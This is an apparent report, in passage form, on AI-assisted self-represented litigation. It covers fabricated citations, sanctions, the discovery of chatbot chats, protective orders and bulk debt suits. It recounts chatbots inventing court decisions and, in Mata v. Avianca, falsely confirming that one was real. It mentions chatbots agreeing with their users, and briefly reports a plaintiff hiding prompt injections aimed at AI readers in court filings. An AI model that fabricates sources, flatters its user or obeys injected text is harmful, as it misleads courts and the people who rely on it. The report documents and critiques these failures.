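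They also found that, without AI, the people who used it would have done worse than those who didn't. If the same is true in court, simply comparing the two groups will understate how much AI helps.

The estimate assumes that the zip-code facts affect relief only through AI use. Neither fact predicted relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports the assumption, but something else about those neighbourhoods could have changed afterwards. The records also cannot show how many people complained only because AI made it easy.

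To get around both problems, Shin and colleagues ran three experiments in which people played the part of a company's complaint handler. In the first, ChatGPT had edited some complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. On a seven-point scale, the 301 participants rated themselves about 0.3 points more likely to offer compensation for the edited ones. The second experiment, with 303 people who had worked in finance, had a similar result. In the third, the edited and original complaints were the same length, and the gain fell to about 0.17 points.

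These gains may not carry over to a lawsuit. The complaint handler reads one person's account, and no lawyer replies to point out what is missing. In court, the employer's lawyer does, so good writing probably helps less. The advantage may also have shrunk since the data ended. Fewer than 10% of complaints looked AI-written then, and a well-written complaint stands out less when most complaints are well written. Companies may also begin to discount complaints that sound like a chatbot.

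### Access to justice or access to drafting

Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may have given people "access to drafting", the ability to produce a complaint they can file, without the ability to survive a judge's first review and obtain a remedy. One reason is that a plausible claim needs facts, which extra legal citations don't add. A chatbot can't include the manager's remark about pregnant packers unless the worker mentions it.

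Cohen-Sasson also told Law360 that AI has removed two filters that used to stop weak lawsuits. The work of writing a complaint put people off, and a lawyer might have warned them that they had no case. A chatbot does the writing and tends to agree with its user. Losing the lawyer's warning seems more serious, because the effort of drafting was a poor test of a claim's merit. It also stopped people with good claims who wrote poorly or worked two jobs.

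Cohen-Sasson gives several replies to this pessimism. If the win rate holds steady while filings rise, more people win. People also value the chance to put their case to someone with authority, and research on how litigants judge courts suggests that they value it even when they lose. Nan Zhong could not find a lawyer for his suits against four universities, so his only realistic way into court was to file alone. In August 2026 he partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

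The value of being heard in court depends on what happens after filing. Nearly half of the AI-flagged cases that had ended did so before the defendant answered, and a plaintiff whose complaint is dismissed in a short order has barely been heard. The hundreds of extra settlements each quarter are stronger evidence that filing helps people, provided that most of them paid something.

Filing a weak complaint can also hurt the plaintiff. She pays the $405 fee unless she qualifies for a waiver, and a dismissal on the merits usually prevents her from suing again over the same events. Someone who might have found a lawyer six months later could lose a good claim this way. But a worker with only 90 days to sue would have lost her claim anyway by waiting six months for a lawyer.

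## Fabricated citations and sanctions

People without lawyers can also hurt their cases by citing law that does not exist. A fabricated citation refers to a decision that no court made, or quotes words that the decision does not contain. Courts treat it as misconduct even when the person who filed it did not know it was fabricated, and they can impose sanctions ranging from a warning to the loss of the case. Lawyers file fabricated citations too, sometimes against people who cannot easily detect them.

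### How a chatbot invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text from everything before it. Its training text includes many court decisions, so it reliably reproduces the form of a citation: two names joined by "v.", a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page and a year.

Suppose the Massachusetts tenant asks a chatbot that is not searching the web for a decision awarding triple damages because a landlord's list of damage was unsworn. If she had asked for the citation to *Haines v. Kerner*, the model would most likely have produced the correct one, because the name and numbers appear together thousands of times in its training data. But no decision fits her request, because *Phillips* went the other way. The model still predicts a case name, perhaps a tenant's surname followed by "v." and the name of a property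 company, then a volume number in the right range, a page, and a year that suits the volume. It does not check the result against a list of real decisions. The summary that follows will probably support her argument, since her question described the decision she hoped to find.

Asking a chatbot to check its own citations may not help. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made the problem famous, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions it had given him, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. ChatGPT said that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The volume and page it had cited fall in the middle of an unrelated decision by a different court.

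Fabricated citations like these are hard to spot by eye. *A close reading of the "AI" fake cases judgment* (Green, 2025) examines five nonexistent cases that a barrister cited in an English housing dispute. All were supposedly recent decisions against local authorities, as a lawyer would expect in such a dispute. One was numbered 2435 for 2020, which was plausible because the Administrative Court numbered at least 3,562 cases that year.

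A tool that searches a database avoids most fabricated citations, because the model can copy citations from retrieved documents instead of predicting them. But a consumer chatbot may not search at all, or its search may find nothing close and the model may generate a citation from its training. It can also put its own paraphrase inside quotation marks. Users can undo the benefit of searching if they later have a chatbot revise the draft and don't check the result. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer wrote an appeal brief, had ChatGPT improve the writing, and filed it without reading the result closely. Of its 23 quotations from court decisions, 21 were fabricated, and the court fined him $10,000.

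AI products sold to lawyers do not remove the risk either. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reviewed the American court decisions about lawyers' AI errors and found 30 to 40 that named such a product, for example CoCounsel or Lexis. In most of the decisions, nobody established which tool the lawyer had used. About half of the decisions that did name a tool named ChatGPT, and Stanford CIS (2025), a Stanford law centre, found the same. ChatGPT's share probably reflects how many people use it more than how often it errs.

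### Who notices

An opposing lawyer is often the first to notice a fabricated citation, because answering a brief means reading the cases it cites. Marc Gunnarsson, who represented himself in a British tax tribunal over £12,918 in pandemic support payments, filed his written argument the day before the hearing, but the tax authority still found that three of the cases he cited did not exist (Scottish Legal News, *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer's failed appeal against HMRC*).

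Sometimes the judge discovers fabricated citations before the opposing side does. PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school after he's caught using ChatGPT* describes an American bankruptcy judge who was puzzled by an argument from a debtor's lawyer, had his staff look into it, and learned that the cases cited for it did not exist. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge handling a discovery dispute found a brief persuasive and looked up its authorities to learn more. Some of them did not exist, and he wrote that he had nearly relied on them in an order.

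Opposing lawyers can also miss fabricated citations. In *Noland*, they did not notice the fabrications until the court raised the matter, so the court refused to make the offending lawyer pay their fees.

Software can now check citations quickly. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes two free tools from the Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener. One lets anyone paste in a citation and see the decision it leads to. The other, for developers, checks every citation in a document against a collection of more than 18 million.

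A failed search does not prove that a case is imaginary, though. Graciela Dela Torre, who had no lawyer, cited a decision in her litigation against the insurer Nippon, and Nippon's lawyers told the court that it existed only in her papers and in "the 'mind' of ChatGPT". According to Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, the Supreme Court of Illinois decided a case of that name in 2011. It was a consumer class action against a computer company, so she misdescribed it, but the insurer's lawyers overstated their accusation.

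### What the main database counts

The best-known count of court decisions involving AI hallucinations is Damien Charlotin's database, which the Stanford researchers used to calibrate their detectors. It listed 129 decisions in late May 2025, when The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* appeared. By December 2025 the total was 712, with five or six new decisions a day (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). It was 1,352 by April 2026. By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334 worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

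Self-represented litigants account for most of the entries. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American decisions, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The split was almost the same in June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

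Lawyers make up a smaller share of fabricated-citation cases in the UK. Lee (2026), a barrister, compiled *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* and attributes 64 of the 100 entries to litigants in person (people without lawyers) and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The entries include suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones. Nearly half come from the Employment Tribunal and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer.

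These figures don't show that laypeople fabricate citations more often than lawyers do, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings either group makes.

Charlotin's quarterly figures have begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth as of 23 November. He told Robert that he largely credits better AI models and tools. This is plausible, particularly since growing AI use in court should have pushed the number up. But the latest quarters are probably incomplete. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves about 944 cases from earlier years, while Ochsner reported only 712 in December 2025, so Charlotin must have added some of those later. Courts also often rule on a brief months after filing, so a fall in decisions lags behind any fall in errors.

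The count is also narrowly defined. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin includes a decision if the court did more than briefly mention AI and concluded, or at least suggested, that one side had relied on invented material. He makes some exceptions where one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. He does not try to track every fake citation, and an entry may record a warning but no penalty.

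A fabricated citation therefore does not appear in the database if nobody checks it, the litigant withdraws the brief after a call from the other side's lawyer, the case settles, or the judge dismisses the case for another reason without comment. Many eviction and debt cases end within minutes and without a written opinion, so the courts where self-representation is most common are probably among those the database covers worst.

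Charlotin told Robert that he does not "think there are that many cases, all things considered". The 885 American entries for self-represented litigants look small beside the 41,490 self-represented cases that reached federal court in fiscal 2025 alone. The comparison is less reassuring if many fabrications go unmentioned. An audit of a random sample of filings would give a better estimate of how common fabrications are than any collection of published decisions.

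### Penalties, from a warning to dismissal

The mildest response is a warning. In Gunnarsson's case, Judge Rupert Jones criticised him for relying on AI without checking its output, but did not consider him highly culpable, because he had no legal training and no professional duties to the court. Gunnarsson lost the case on its merits.

A court can also strike a filing, meaning it disregards the document. The retired judge in *Lacey* struck the plaintiff's supplemental briefs and refused to order disclosure of the documents she had asked for, although she herself had done nothing wrong. He also made her two law firms pay about $31,000 of the other side's costs.

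Costs orders can be large even for people without lawyers. Ehrlich (2025), in a review of American sanctions, includes *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), in which a Missouri appeals court ordered a self-represented employer to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees. He was appealing against an award of unpaid wages, and only two of the 24 case citations in his brief were genuine. He said he had hired an online consultant to prepare it. The highest figure in Charlotin's entries for people outside the legal profession may be an English order for £100,000 against a man who had relied on an invented Privy Council decision, among other falsehoods.

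In *Gutierrez v. In re Gutierrez* (2024), a Florida appeals court dismissed a self-represented man's appeals in a probate dispute after finding that most of the cases he cited were "phantom case law". It also barred him from filing anything more in related probate matters unless a lawyer signed it. Such a restriction could prevent someone who cannot afford a lawyer from continuing the dispute.

The most severe sanction in an ordinary civil case is dismissal. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed *Saxena v. Martinez-Hernandez* (2025), and Ehrlich quotes the judge's reasons: the AI-generated cases, the plaintiff's refusal to accept responsibility for them, and a history of abusive tactics in the litigation. It would be much harsher to dismiss the suit of someone who cited a single invented case and admitted the mistake straight away.

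Admitting the mistake also matters for lawyers. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon judge called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted the fake cases from a brief but left in the statements of law they had been cited to support. That case produced the largest sum in Vaquill's data for American lawyers, $110,204. The median among the 158 lawyers' entries with a dollar figure is $3,000.

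### How courts treat laypeople and lawyers

Laypeople and lawyers face similar duties but different penalties. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, to make a reasonable inquiry into the law first. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, so a judge can expect less of a tenant than of her landlord's lawyer. Lawyers can also lose their licences. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days, after he failed to tell the court about the fake cases and falsely blamed an intern. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from continuing to represent his clients and ordered him to pay up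 to $10,000.

A self-represented tenant has no law license to suspend, and a court gains little by fining someone who has no money. That leaves penalties that affect the case, such as striking a filing or dismissing a claim. So although judges seem readier to forgive laypeople at first, a layperson who cites fabricated cases again risks losing the claim, whereas a lawyer usually pays a fine of a few thousand dollars. The lawyer's client may also suffer, as in *Lacey*.

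England's leading judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court considered two incidents together. The first was the housing dispute whose invented cases Green examined. A law centre and a pupil (trainee) barrister were acting for a homeless man who was suing the council over temporary accommodation. The council's lawyers could not find five of the cited cases and asked for copies, but the law centre played the problem down as cosmetic. The judges did not accept the barrister's account of where the cases had come from.

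The other incident arose in an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank. Of 45 citations in the claimant's documents, 18 were to cases that did not exist, according to *High Court warns lawyers over AI misuse after fake case-law citations* (2025). The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had filed it unchecked. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between a layperson and a lawyer, since they shared responsibility for the same 18 citations. The claimant apologised, and the court directed its criticism at the solicitor, finding it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

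The court did not start contempt proceedings against the barrister or the solicitor (Simpson, *High Court warns lawyers over AI use after 'fake' cases cited*), but it referred the lawyers involved to their regulators. It also set out what judges can do in future cases, from a public rebuke to a referral to the police. More broadly, the court said that freely available chatbots "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research" (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, 2026). That was fair for a chatbot answering from its training, but it was already becoming outdated for one that searches, as Vals AI's comparison showed four months later. The point of the judgment is the duty to check, which applies however good the tool is.

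English judges have been gentler with litigants in person than with lawyers. In the first reported British case, *Harber v HMRC* (2023), the tribunal accepted that Mrs Harber had not known her cases were invented, and rejected her appeal for other reasons. In *D (a child) (recusal)*, the judge absolved a self-represented mother of any intention to mislead and said that litigants in person are in a difficult position when they have to make legal arguments, according to Law Society Gazette's *London court absolves mother after AI use*. The Upper Tribunal referred a barrister to his regulator over one fictitious judgment from ChatGPT, according to EIN, an immigration law service.

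This patience has limits, and litigants can reach them without inventing cases. On 17 September 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave judgment in *Hancox v Sutherland*, an appeal by a man whose employment claim had been struck out. He had used ChatGPT to draft his skeleton argument, the short written outline that each side files before a hearing. The limit was 20 pages, but his ran to 300 pages and 132,000 words, which would take nearly nine hours to read at an ordinary pace. *When Chat GPT Drafted a "Skeleton" Argument* (Exall, 2026) summarises the tribunal's warning that litigants remain responsible for documents AI has drafted and must follow the rules. A page limit is much easier for a layperson to follow than a duty to verify case law, so it seems reasonable to hold him to it.

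### Who can check whom

The employer's lawyer can check every citation in our pregnant worker's complaint in a few minutes. Whether the worker can check the employer's motion to dismiss as quickly depends on the kind of error. Hicks distinguishes several kinds, and the gap between the two sides is smaller for some than for others.

| Error in a brief | What catches it | The lawyer | The person without a lawyer |
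|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation | Software that checks the whole brief | Free lookup, one citation at a time |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Reading it | Trained to spot this | Can usually read it free, but may not see the flaw |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator | Included in a paid subscription | No full free equivalent yet |

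If the motion cites 25 decisions, the worker can look them all up in less than an hour at two minutes each, but reading them at half an hour each takes more than 12 hours. The Free Law Project offers a connector that lets several popular chatbots search CourtListener, so she could ask one to find each case and compare it with the employer's description. She would still need to check anything it flagged before accusing a lawyer of misconduct.

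An unrepresented litigant would also have to know that she can check her opponent's citations. When Mrs Harber was told that the cases she had cited were fake, she asked the tribunal how it could be confident that the tax authority's were genuine. The tribunal answered that the authority had supplied the full judgments and that she could find them on free public websites, which she had not known about. American courts do not generally require lawyers to give an unrepresented opponent copies of published decisions, though some require copies of unpublished ones.

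The burden of checking citations can also fall on the side with a lawyer. A chatbot can produce a false citation in a second, and the opposing lawyer then spends billable minutes establishing that it is false. The lawyer's client can often afford this, and proving a fabrication gives the client a strong argument against the whole filing. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, an alert for business clients, advises defence lawyers to watch for fabricated citations.

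Large firms make the same mistakes. Lou and Shin point to errors by prominent firms in April 2026 as evidence that fabrication is a problem even for sophisticated users. That month Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge in New York for AI-generated errors in a filing, including fabricated citations. It said its lawyers had not followed its own rules for checking AI output. The other side's lawyers had found the errors, but a tenant or debtor without a lawyer might not have.

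Fabricated citations can end up in a court order if nobody catches them in time. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order against a woman who wanted to reopen her divorce. The order, which her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted, relied on two decisions that did not exist, as a two-minute search would have revealed. When she pointed this out on appeal, the lawyer filed a brief that cited more fabricated cases, including one to support a demand that she pay the former husband's legal fees. The appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

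The closest documented example of a lawyer filing fabricated citations against people without lawyers is a small-claims appeal in the English Midlands, in which the appellant's solicitors filed false authorities. County Court at Dudley's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026) records the contempt hearing held in April 2026. None of the opponents (a micro bar, a lettings company and a couple) attended or had a lawyer there, so the judge had to deal with the solicitor without help from the side that the false authorities could have harmed.

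Such examples could be rare for two reasons. Lawyers may seldom fabricate citations against unrepresented people, perhaps because those cases need little legal argument. Or they may do it about as often as in other cases, without their opponents noticing. Published decisions cannot show which explanation is correct, because fabrications that go unnoticed do not appear in them. A court could easily find out by running the Free Law Project's citation checker over lawyers' filings in cases where the other side has no lawyer. Motions to dismiss would be a good place to start, since they cite much more law than a typical debt complaint.

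## How represented opponents respond

Besides checking the citations of opponents who use AI, some lawyers demand to see what those opponents typed into a chatbot. Defence firms now advise businesses on which AI-drafted suits to fight. Cases also involve more paperwork than they did before ChatGPT, but it is unclear how much of the increase comes from one side reacting to the other.

### More documents in cases with and without lawyers

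Courts log each motion, response, order and notice as a docket entry. Shah and Levy counted the entries in the first 180 days of each case in 54 of the 94 federal districts. Those 54 districts handle about 80% of self-represented cases.

| Type of case | Entries per case before ChatGPT | Entries per case, second quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one side has no lawyer | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
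| Of these, simple categories | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Of these, complex categories | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Both sides have lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |

Entries also rose by 23% in cases where both sides have lawyers, so the increase in the first row may not be a response to AI-drafted papers from self-represented litigants. Shah and Levy interpret both increases as the result of easier drafting for everyone. Opposing lawyers could also be reacting to each other, as the arms-race argument predicts.

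The counts combine the litigant's motions, the opposing lawyer's responses and the judge's orders. If easier drafting had added 23% to the entries in every kind of case, self-represented cases would have risen from 16.9 entries to about 20.8, which leaves 2.5 entries per case to explain. Laypeople may have filed them because AI helps them more than it helps lawyers, opposing lawyers may have filed them in response, or judges may have issued more orders about defective papers. Counting each side's filings and the judge's orders separately would help settle this.

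These figures are averages, so a few prolific litigants could also account for much of the rise. An extra 6.4 entries per case could come from about six more in every case, or from 64 more in one case out of ten. The increase began only in 2025, which Shah and Levy attribute to the time people take to adopt a new tool.

### What defence firms advise

In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, Colbert describes why AI-assisted complaints take longer to answer. She worked at a Minneapolis defence firm in the summer of 2025 and saw complaints that looked professional but contained inconsistent claims or law that did not apply. The firm's lawyers had to address every claim, even one copied from a template, to avoid conceding it. They also had to check every citation, so their motions to dismiss became longer. This is one person's account of one firm, but it is consistent with the docket figures.

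Colbert also noticed that many of the complaints repeated the same language, which should make the second answer cheaper than the first. Mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, seem to face the same repetition. The trade journalist Lee (2026) reports in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* that lawyers keep finding debunked arguments in recent self-represented suits. A servicer that meets the same argument 50 times can reuse most of one brief, so it pays less per case than a café that meets the argument once.

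Lawyers at the firm Stradley Ronon recommend that companies assess every such suit early and consistently, according to Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*. In our pregnant worker's case, the employer's lawyer would check whether any claim could survive a motion to dismiss. If the complaint quotes the manager's remark, the lawyer might suggest settling before discovery begins. If it doesn't, the lawyer would probably move to dismiss, which is usually the cheapest way to end the case because it comes before most discovery.

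Recovering the cost of the defence is harder because American litigants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win. A defendant generally needs a specific statute or proof of misconduct to recover its fees. Lewis Brisbois' *Subpoena For AI Prompts Of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* (2026) advises lawyers who find a fabricated citation to record the time spent on it and ask the court for costs. If a litigant keeps filing, the defendant can also ask the judge to limit further filings, for instance by requiring the court's permission for each one.

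These recommendations don't show what most defendants do, and law firms publish them partly to attract clients. Lewis Brisbois expects "more demands and more motion practice", which is work it would bill for. ArentFox Schiff warns businesses that baseless cases may now survive a first screening and last longer. But in Shah and Levy's data, self-represented cases end as quickly as they did before ChatGPT. Stradley Ronon's advice is less obviously self-interested, since an early assessment can reduce the client's later fees.

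Lawyers who use AI to read long filings also need to know what is in them, because a filing can contain hidden text aimed at the AI. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that a Connecticut judge caught a self-represented plaintiff hiding such text in his filings.

### Settle or fight

The law firm ArentFox Schiff advises companies to rethink when they settle, since a case they once expected to end quickly may now need more work. It also advises them to keep defending meritless cases, because a reputation for settling costs more in the long run.

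Suppose a worthless claim would cost a company $20,000 to defeat and the plaintiff would accept $5,000. Settling saves $15,000 on that case, but if four more people hear about it and bring similar claims that settle for the same amount, the company pays $25,000 in total. AI makes these later claims more likely because people can now draft a complaint in an evening. A company that fights the first claim to deter others is acting as Galanter's repeat player, except that it fights bad claims as well as inconvenient ones. A defendant that expects to be sued only once has no reputation to protect and would do better to settle.

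AI probably gives large defendants a reason to fight weak claims harder and settle strong ones sooner. Shah and Levy do not break down settlements by defendant size or claim strength, so their data can't confirm either effect.

### What a meritless suit costs

The best-known count of filings comes from Nippon, a large company. Graciela Dela Torre, whose citation Nippon's lawyers wrongly called imaginary, had settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon and released it from further claims. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* gives Nippon's account that she turned to ChatGPT after her lawyer declined to reopen the case. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that Nippon's complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements, followed by a new lawsuit.

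Nippon says it spent nearly $300,000 responding. Product Law Perspective's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026) counts more than 60 filings, which works out to roughly $5,000 each. Nippon is suing OpenAI, partly to recover the money, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure. OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*).

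A small business facing a meritless suit may well be the weaker side even though it has a lawyer. Nobody seems to have measured the cost to small defendants, but if, for example, a café's lawyer needs 30 hours at $350 an hour to get a federal suit dismissed, the café pays $10,500. The plaintiff pays the $405 filing fee, or nothing up front with a waiver. If the café is incorporated, it cannot represent itself with a chatbot's help as the plaintiff can, because federal courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer.

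The café is also unlikely to get its money back. According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, American courts had imposed monetary sanctions on at least 24 self-represented litigants over their use of AI by March 2026. That is a tiny share of those who file, and many plaintiffs could not pay anyway. Colbert writes that defence firms absorb the extra cost, but a firm that bills by the hour passes it on to the client or the client's insurer.

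### Whether the other side can read the chats

Suppose our worker asks a chatbot whether being late for work four times that spring hurts her case. Her employer could ask for that conversation in discovery, though two rules might keep the employer from getting it.

- Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and her lawyer that both keep confidential and that serve to get or give legal advice. Telling an outsider usually ends the protection.
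- Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares because of a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. Under the federal civil rules, it extends to documents prepared by "another party or its representative". Showing them to an outsider does not end the protection unless the outsider is an opponent or is likely to pass them to one.

On 10 February 2026 two federal judges, in different states, ruled on whether these protections cover chatbot conversations. They reached opposite results.

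Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) explained the first ruling a week later, in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, a former executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. The FBI searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he had used Claude to work out what he might argue. His lawyers had not told him to use it.

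Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on what users typed and to disclose it to others, including government regulators. Heppner could not make the conversations privileged afterwards by sending them to his lawyers. If he had typed in anything his lawyers had told him, he had given up the privilege for that information. Rakoff left open whether the answer would change if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude.

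Work-product protection did not cover Heppner's documents because, in Rakoff's view, it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and the documents neither came from Heppner's lawyers nor reflected their strategy at the time.

The second ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, concerned an employment suit much more like our worker's. Sohyon Warner was representing herself after her lawyers withdrew. The company demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit and argued that she had given up any protection by using ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand and wrote that the company's "preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate". He reasoned that work-product protection also belongs to a party without a lawyer, and that typing into ChatGPT does not disclose anything to an opponent because AI programs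 "are tools, not persons". He also let the company withhold its own lawyers' investigation reports from Warner, reasoning that neither side should get the other's thinking.

*Warner* is a weaker precedent than it sounds because Patti could have rejected the company's demand solely for missing the deadline. He gave his other reasons as alternative grounds.

The facts help reconcile the two rulings. Heppner had lawyers, and his conversations were separate from their work, while Warner had no lawyer. A third judge drew this distinction in *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado case decided on 30 March, noting that a self-represented litigant is "simultaneously the party and the advocate" (EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (2026)). But the judges also disagree about the law. If the protection covers only lawyers' thinking, as Rakoff wrote, a person without a lawyer gets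 none. If it covers what a party prepares, as the civil rule's wording suggests, even Heppner's notes might have qualified in a civil suit.

Later rulings have mostly followed *Warner*. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* reports at least eight opinions on AI and discovery in about four months of 2026, none yet reviewed by an appeals court. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's ChatGPT records. A judge in New Mexico protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI conversations but limited the ruling to that case.

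A Texas court went further in June in *Tate Group v. Legacy*. The judge privately read the ChatGPT conversations of a non-lawyer acting for a company and protected most of them, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) and Baker Donelson. That company was not a person representing herself, so the distinction that reconciles *Heppner* and *Warner* may not last. For now, at least in federal court, a person who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot on her own seems to run a greater risk of disclosure than someone without a lawyer.

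In Britain, it has not been decided whether a litigant in person loses protection for her own preparation by putting it into an AI tool. Charlotin's *AI Discovery* lists one British decision, *Munir* (2025), in which the Upper Tribunal, addressing lawyers, said that putting client letters into a tool like ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives legal privilege.

Lewis Brisbois still advises lawyers to pursue the other side's AI chats. It suggests narrower demands, a notice telling the opponent to preserve her chats, and questions about which tool she used and when. It also advises lawyers to claim protection for their own AI prompts. Our worker could make the same demands of the employer's lawyer, but only if she knows that she can.

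The protection has limits that a layperson could easily miss. It covers the worker's conversation with the chatbot but not the facts, so the employer's lawyer can still ask her under oath how often she was late. It also does not let her consult the chatbot while she answers. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a self-represented plaintiff kept ChatGPT open during her sworn interview and refused to say whether she was giving it the questions, citing attorney-client privilege. The judge told her she had no such privilege without an attorney and barred her from using AI to answer.

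### Confidential documents

The opponent's own documents are a greater obstacle. Companies often hand over documents only under a protective order, which limits how the recipient may use them, and courts have begun adding clauses about AI to these orders. The order in *Morgan* allows a party to put confidential documents only into tools whose provider has agreed by contract not to train on them and to delete them on request. The judge acknowledged that this rules out most cheap or free chatbots and may disadvantage people without lawyers. In a Kansas chemicals case, the court barred even non-confidential discovery material from open AI tools.

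A more recent Kansas ruling shows how easily a litigant can break such an order. Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, was defending a trademark suit by Airbnb. The protective order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting confidential documents to an AI tool. He kept Airbnb's files on his computer but gave Codex, OpenAI's AI agent, access to the folder, and argued that he had uploaded nothing. The magistrate judge ruled on 2 December 2026 that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's reasonable expenses for its sanctions motion. She refused Airbnb's requests to ban him from using AI in the case altogether and to strike his AI-assisted filings.

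Companies have good reasons for these clauses, because a leaked trade secret is hard to get back. But a paid account may not satisfy the clauses. Tillman had at least a business-level ChatGPT plan, yet he told Airbnb that he could not certify what happened to copies in the provider's backups. A law firm can negotiate the required terms with its vendor and spread the cost over many clients. If our worker's employer hands over 4,000 confidential emails under such an order, its lawyers can search them with AI in an afternoon, while she may have to read them herself.

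## Evictions and debt collection

Our pregnant worker chose to sue and had months to prepare. A tenant or debtor gets court papers with a deadline and often loses by default if they miss it. Very few people respond to these suits, and court data so far show no sign that AI has changed that. For people who do ask a chatbot, these cases may be where AI could help most, since getting them to respond on time can prevent a default judgment.

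### Suing in bulk

American courts received up to 4.7 million debt collection suits in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). A few companies file a large share of them. Ten plaintiffs brought 80% of Connecticut's debt suits in 2024, up from 64% in 2019, and 47% of Indiana's, up from 28%. Many of the biggest filers are debt buyers, which buy unpaid accounts for a few cents on the dollar and sue in their own names. One of them, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many suits in 2025 as in 2019. It accounted for 23% of filings in the four states with data, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

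Eviction cases are less concentrated among a few plaintiffs. Five management companies bring about 21% of the eviction cases in Washington, DC, according to New America (2026), and one building there with 449 units had 104 filings in nine months. In Dane County, Wisconsin, EDDP (2025), a local eviction-defence partnership, found that ten landlords brought more than a quarter of the cases. It also found that 30% of the tenants in eviction court in one quarter had faced at least one other filing since the start of 2024. Some landlords therefore seem to file partly to collect rent.

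Bulk filing was possible before generative AI. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey law firm that relied on software and support staff to decide whom to sue. The firm filed hundreds of thousands of suits in about five years, and its lawyers sometimes spent less than 30 seconds reviewing a case. Large landlords can work in a similar way, because the software that records rent payments also shows who is behind.

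Nobody seems to have measured how much landlords and collectors now use AI to sue. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts told The Journalist's Resource that she would be surprised if law firms were not using AI for first drafts of debt petitions. Her organisation's brief, *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?*, found that contract cases, which include debt suits, rose 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023 across 28 states. It suggests AI as a possible cause but has no data on who used it.

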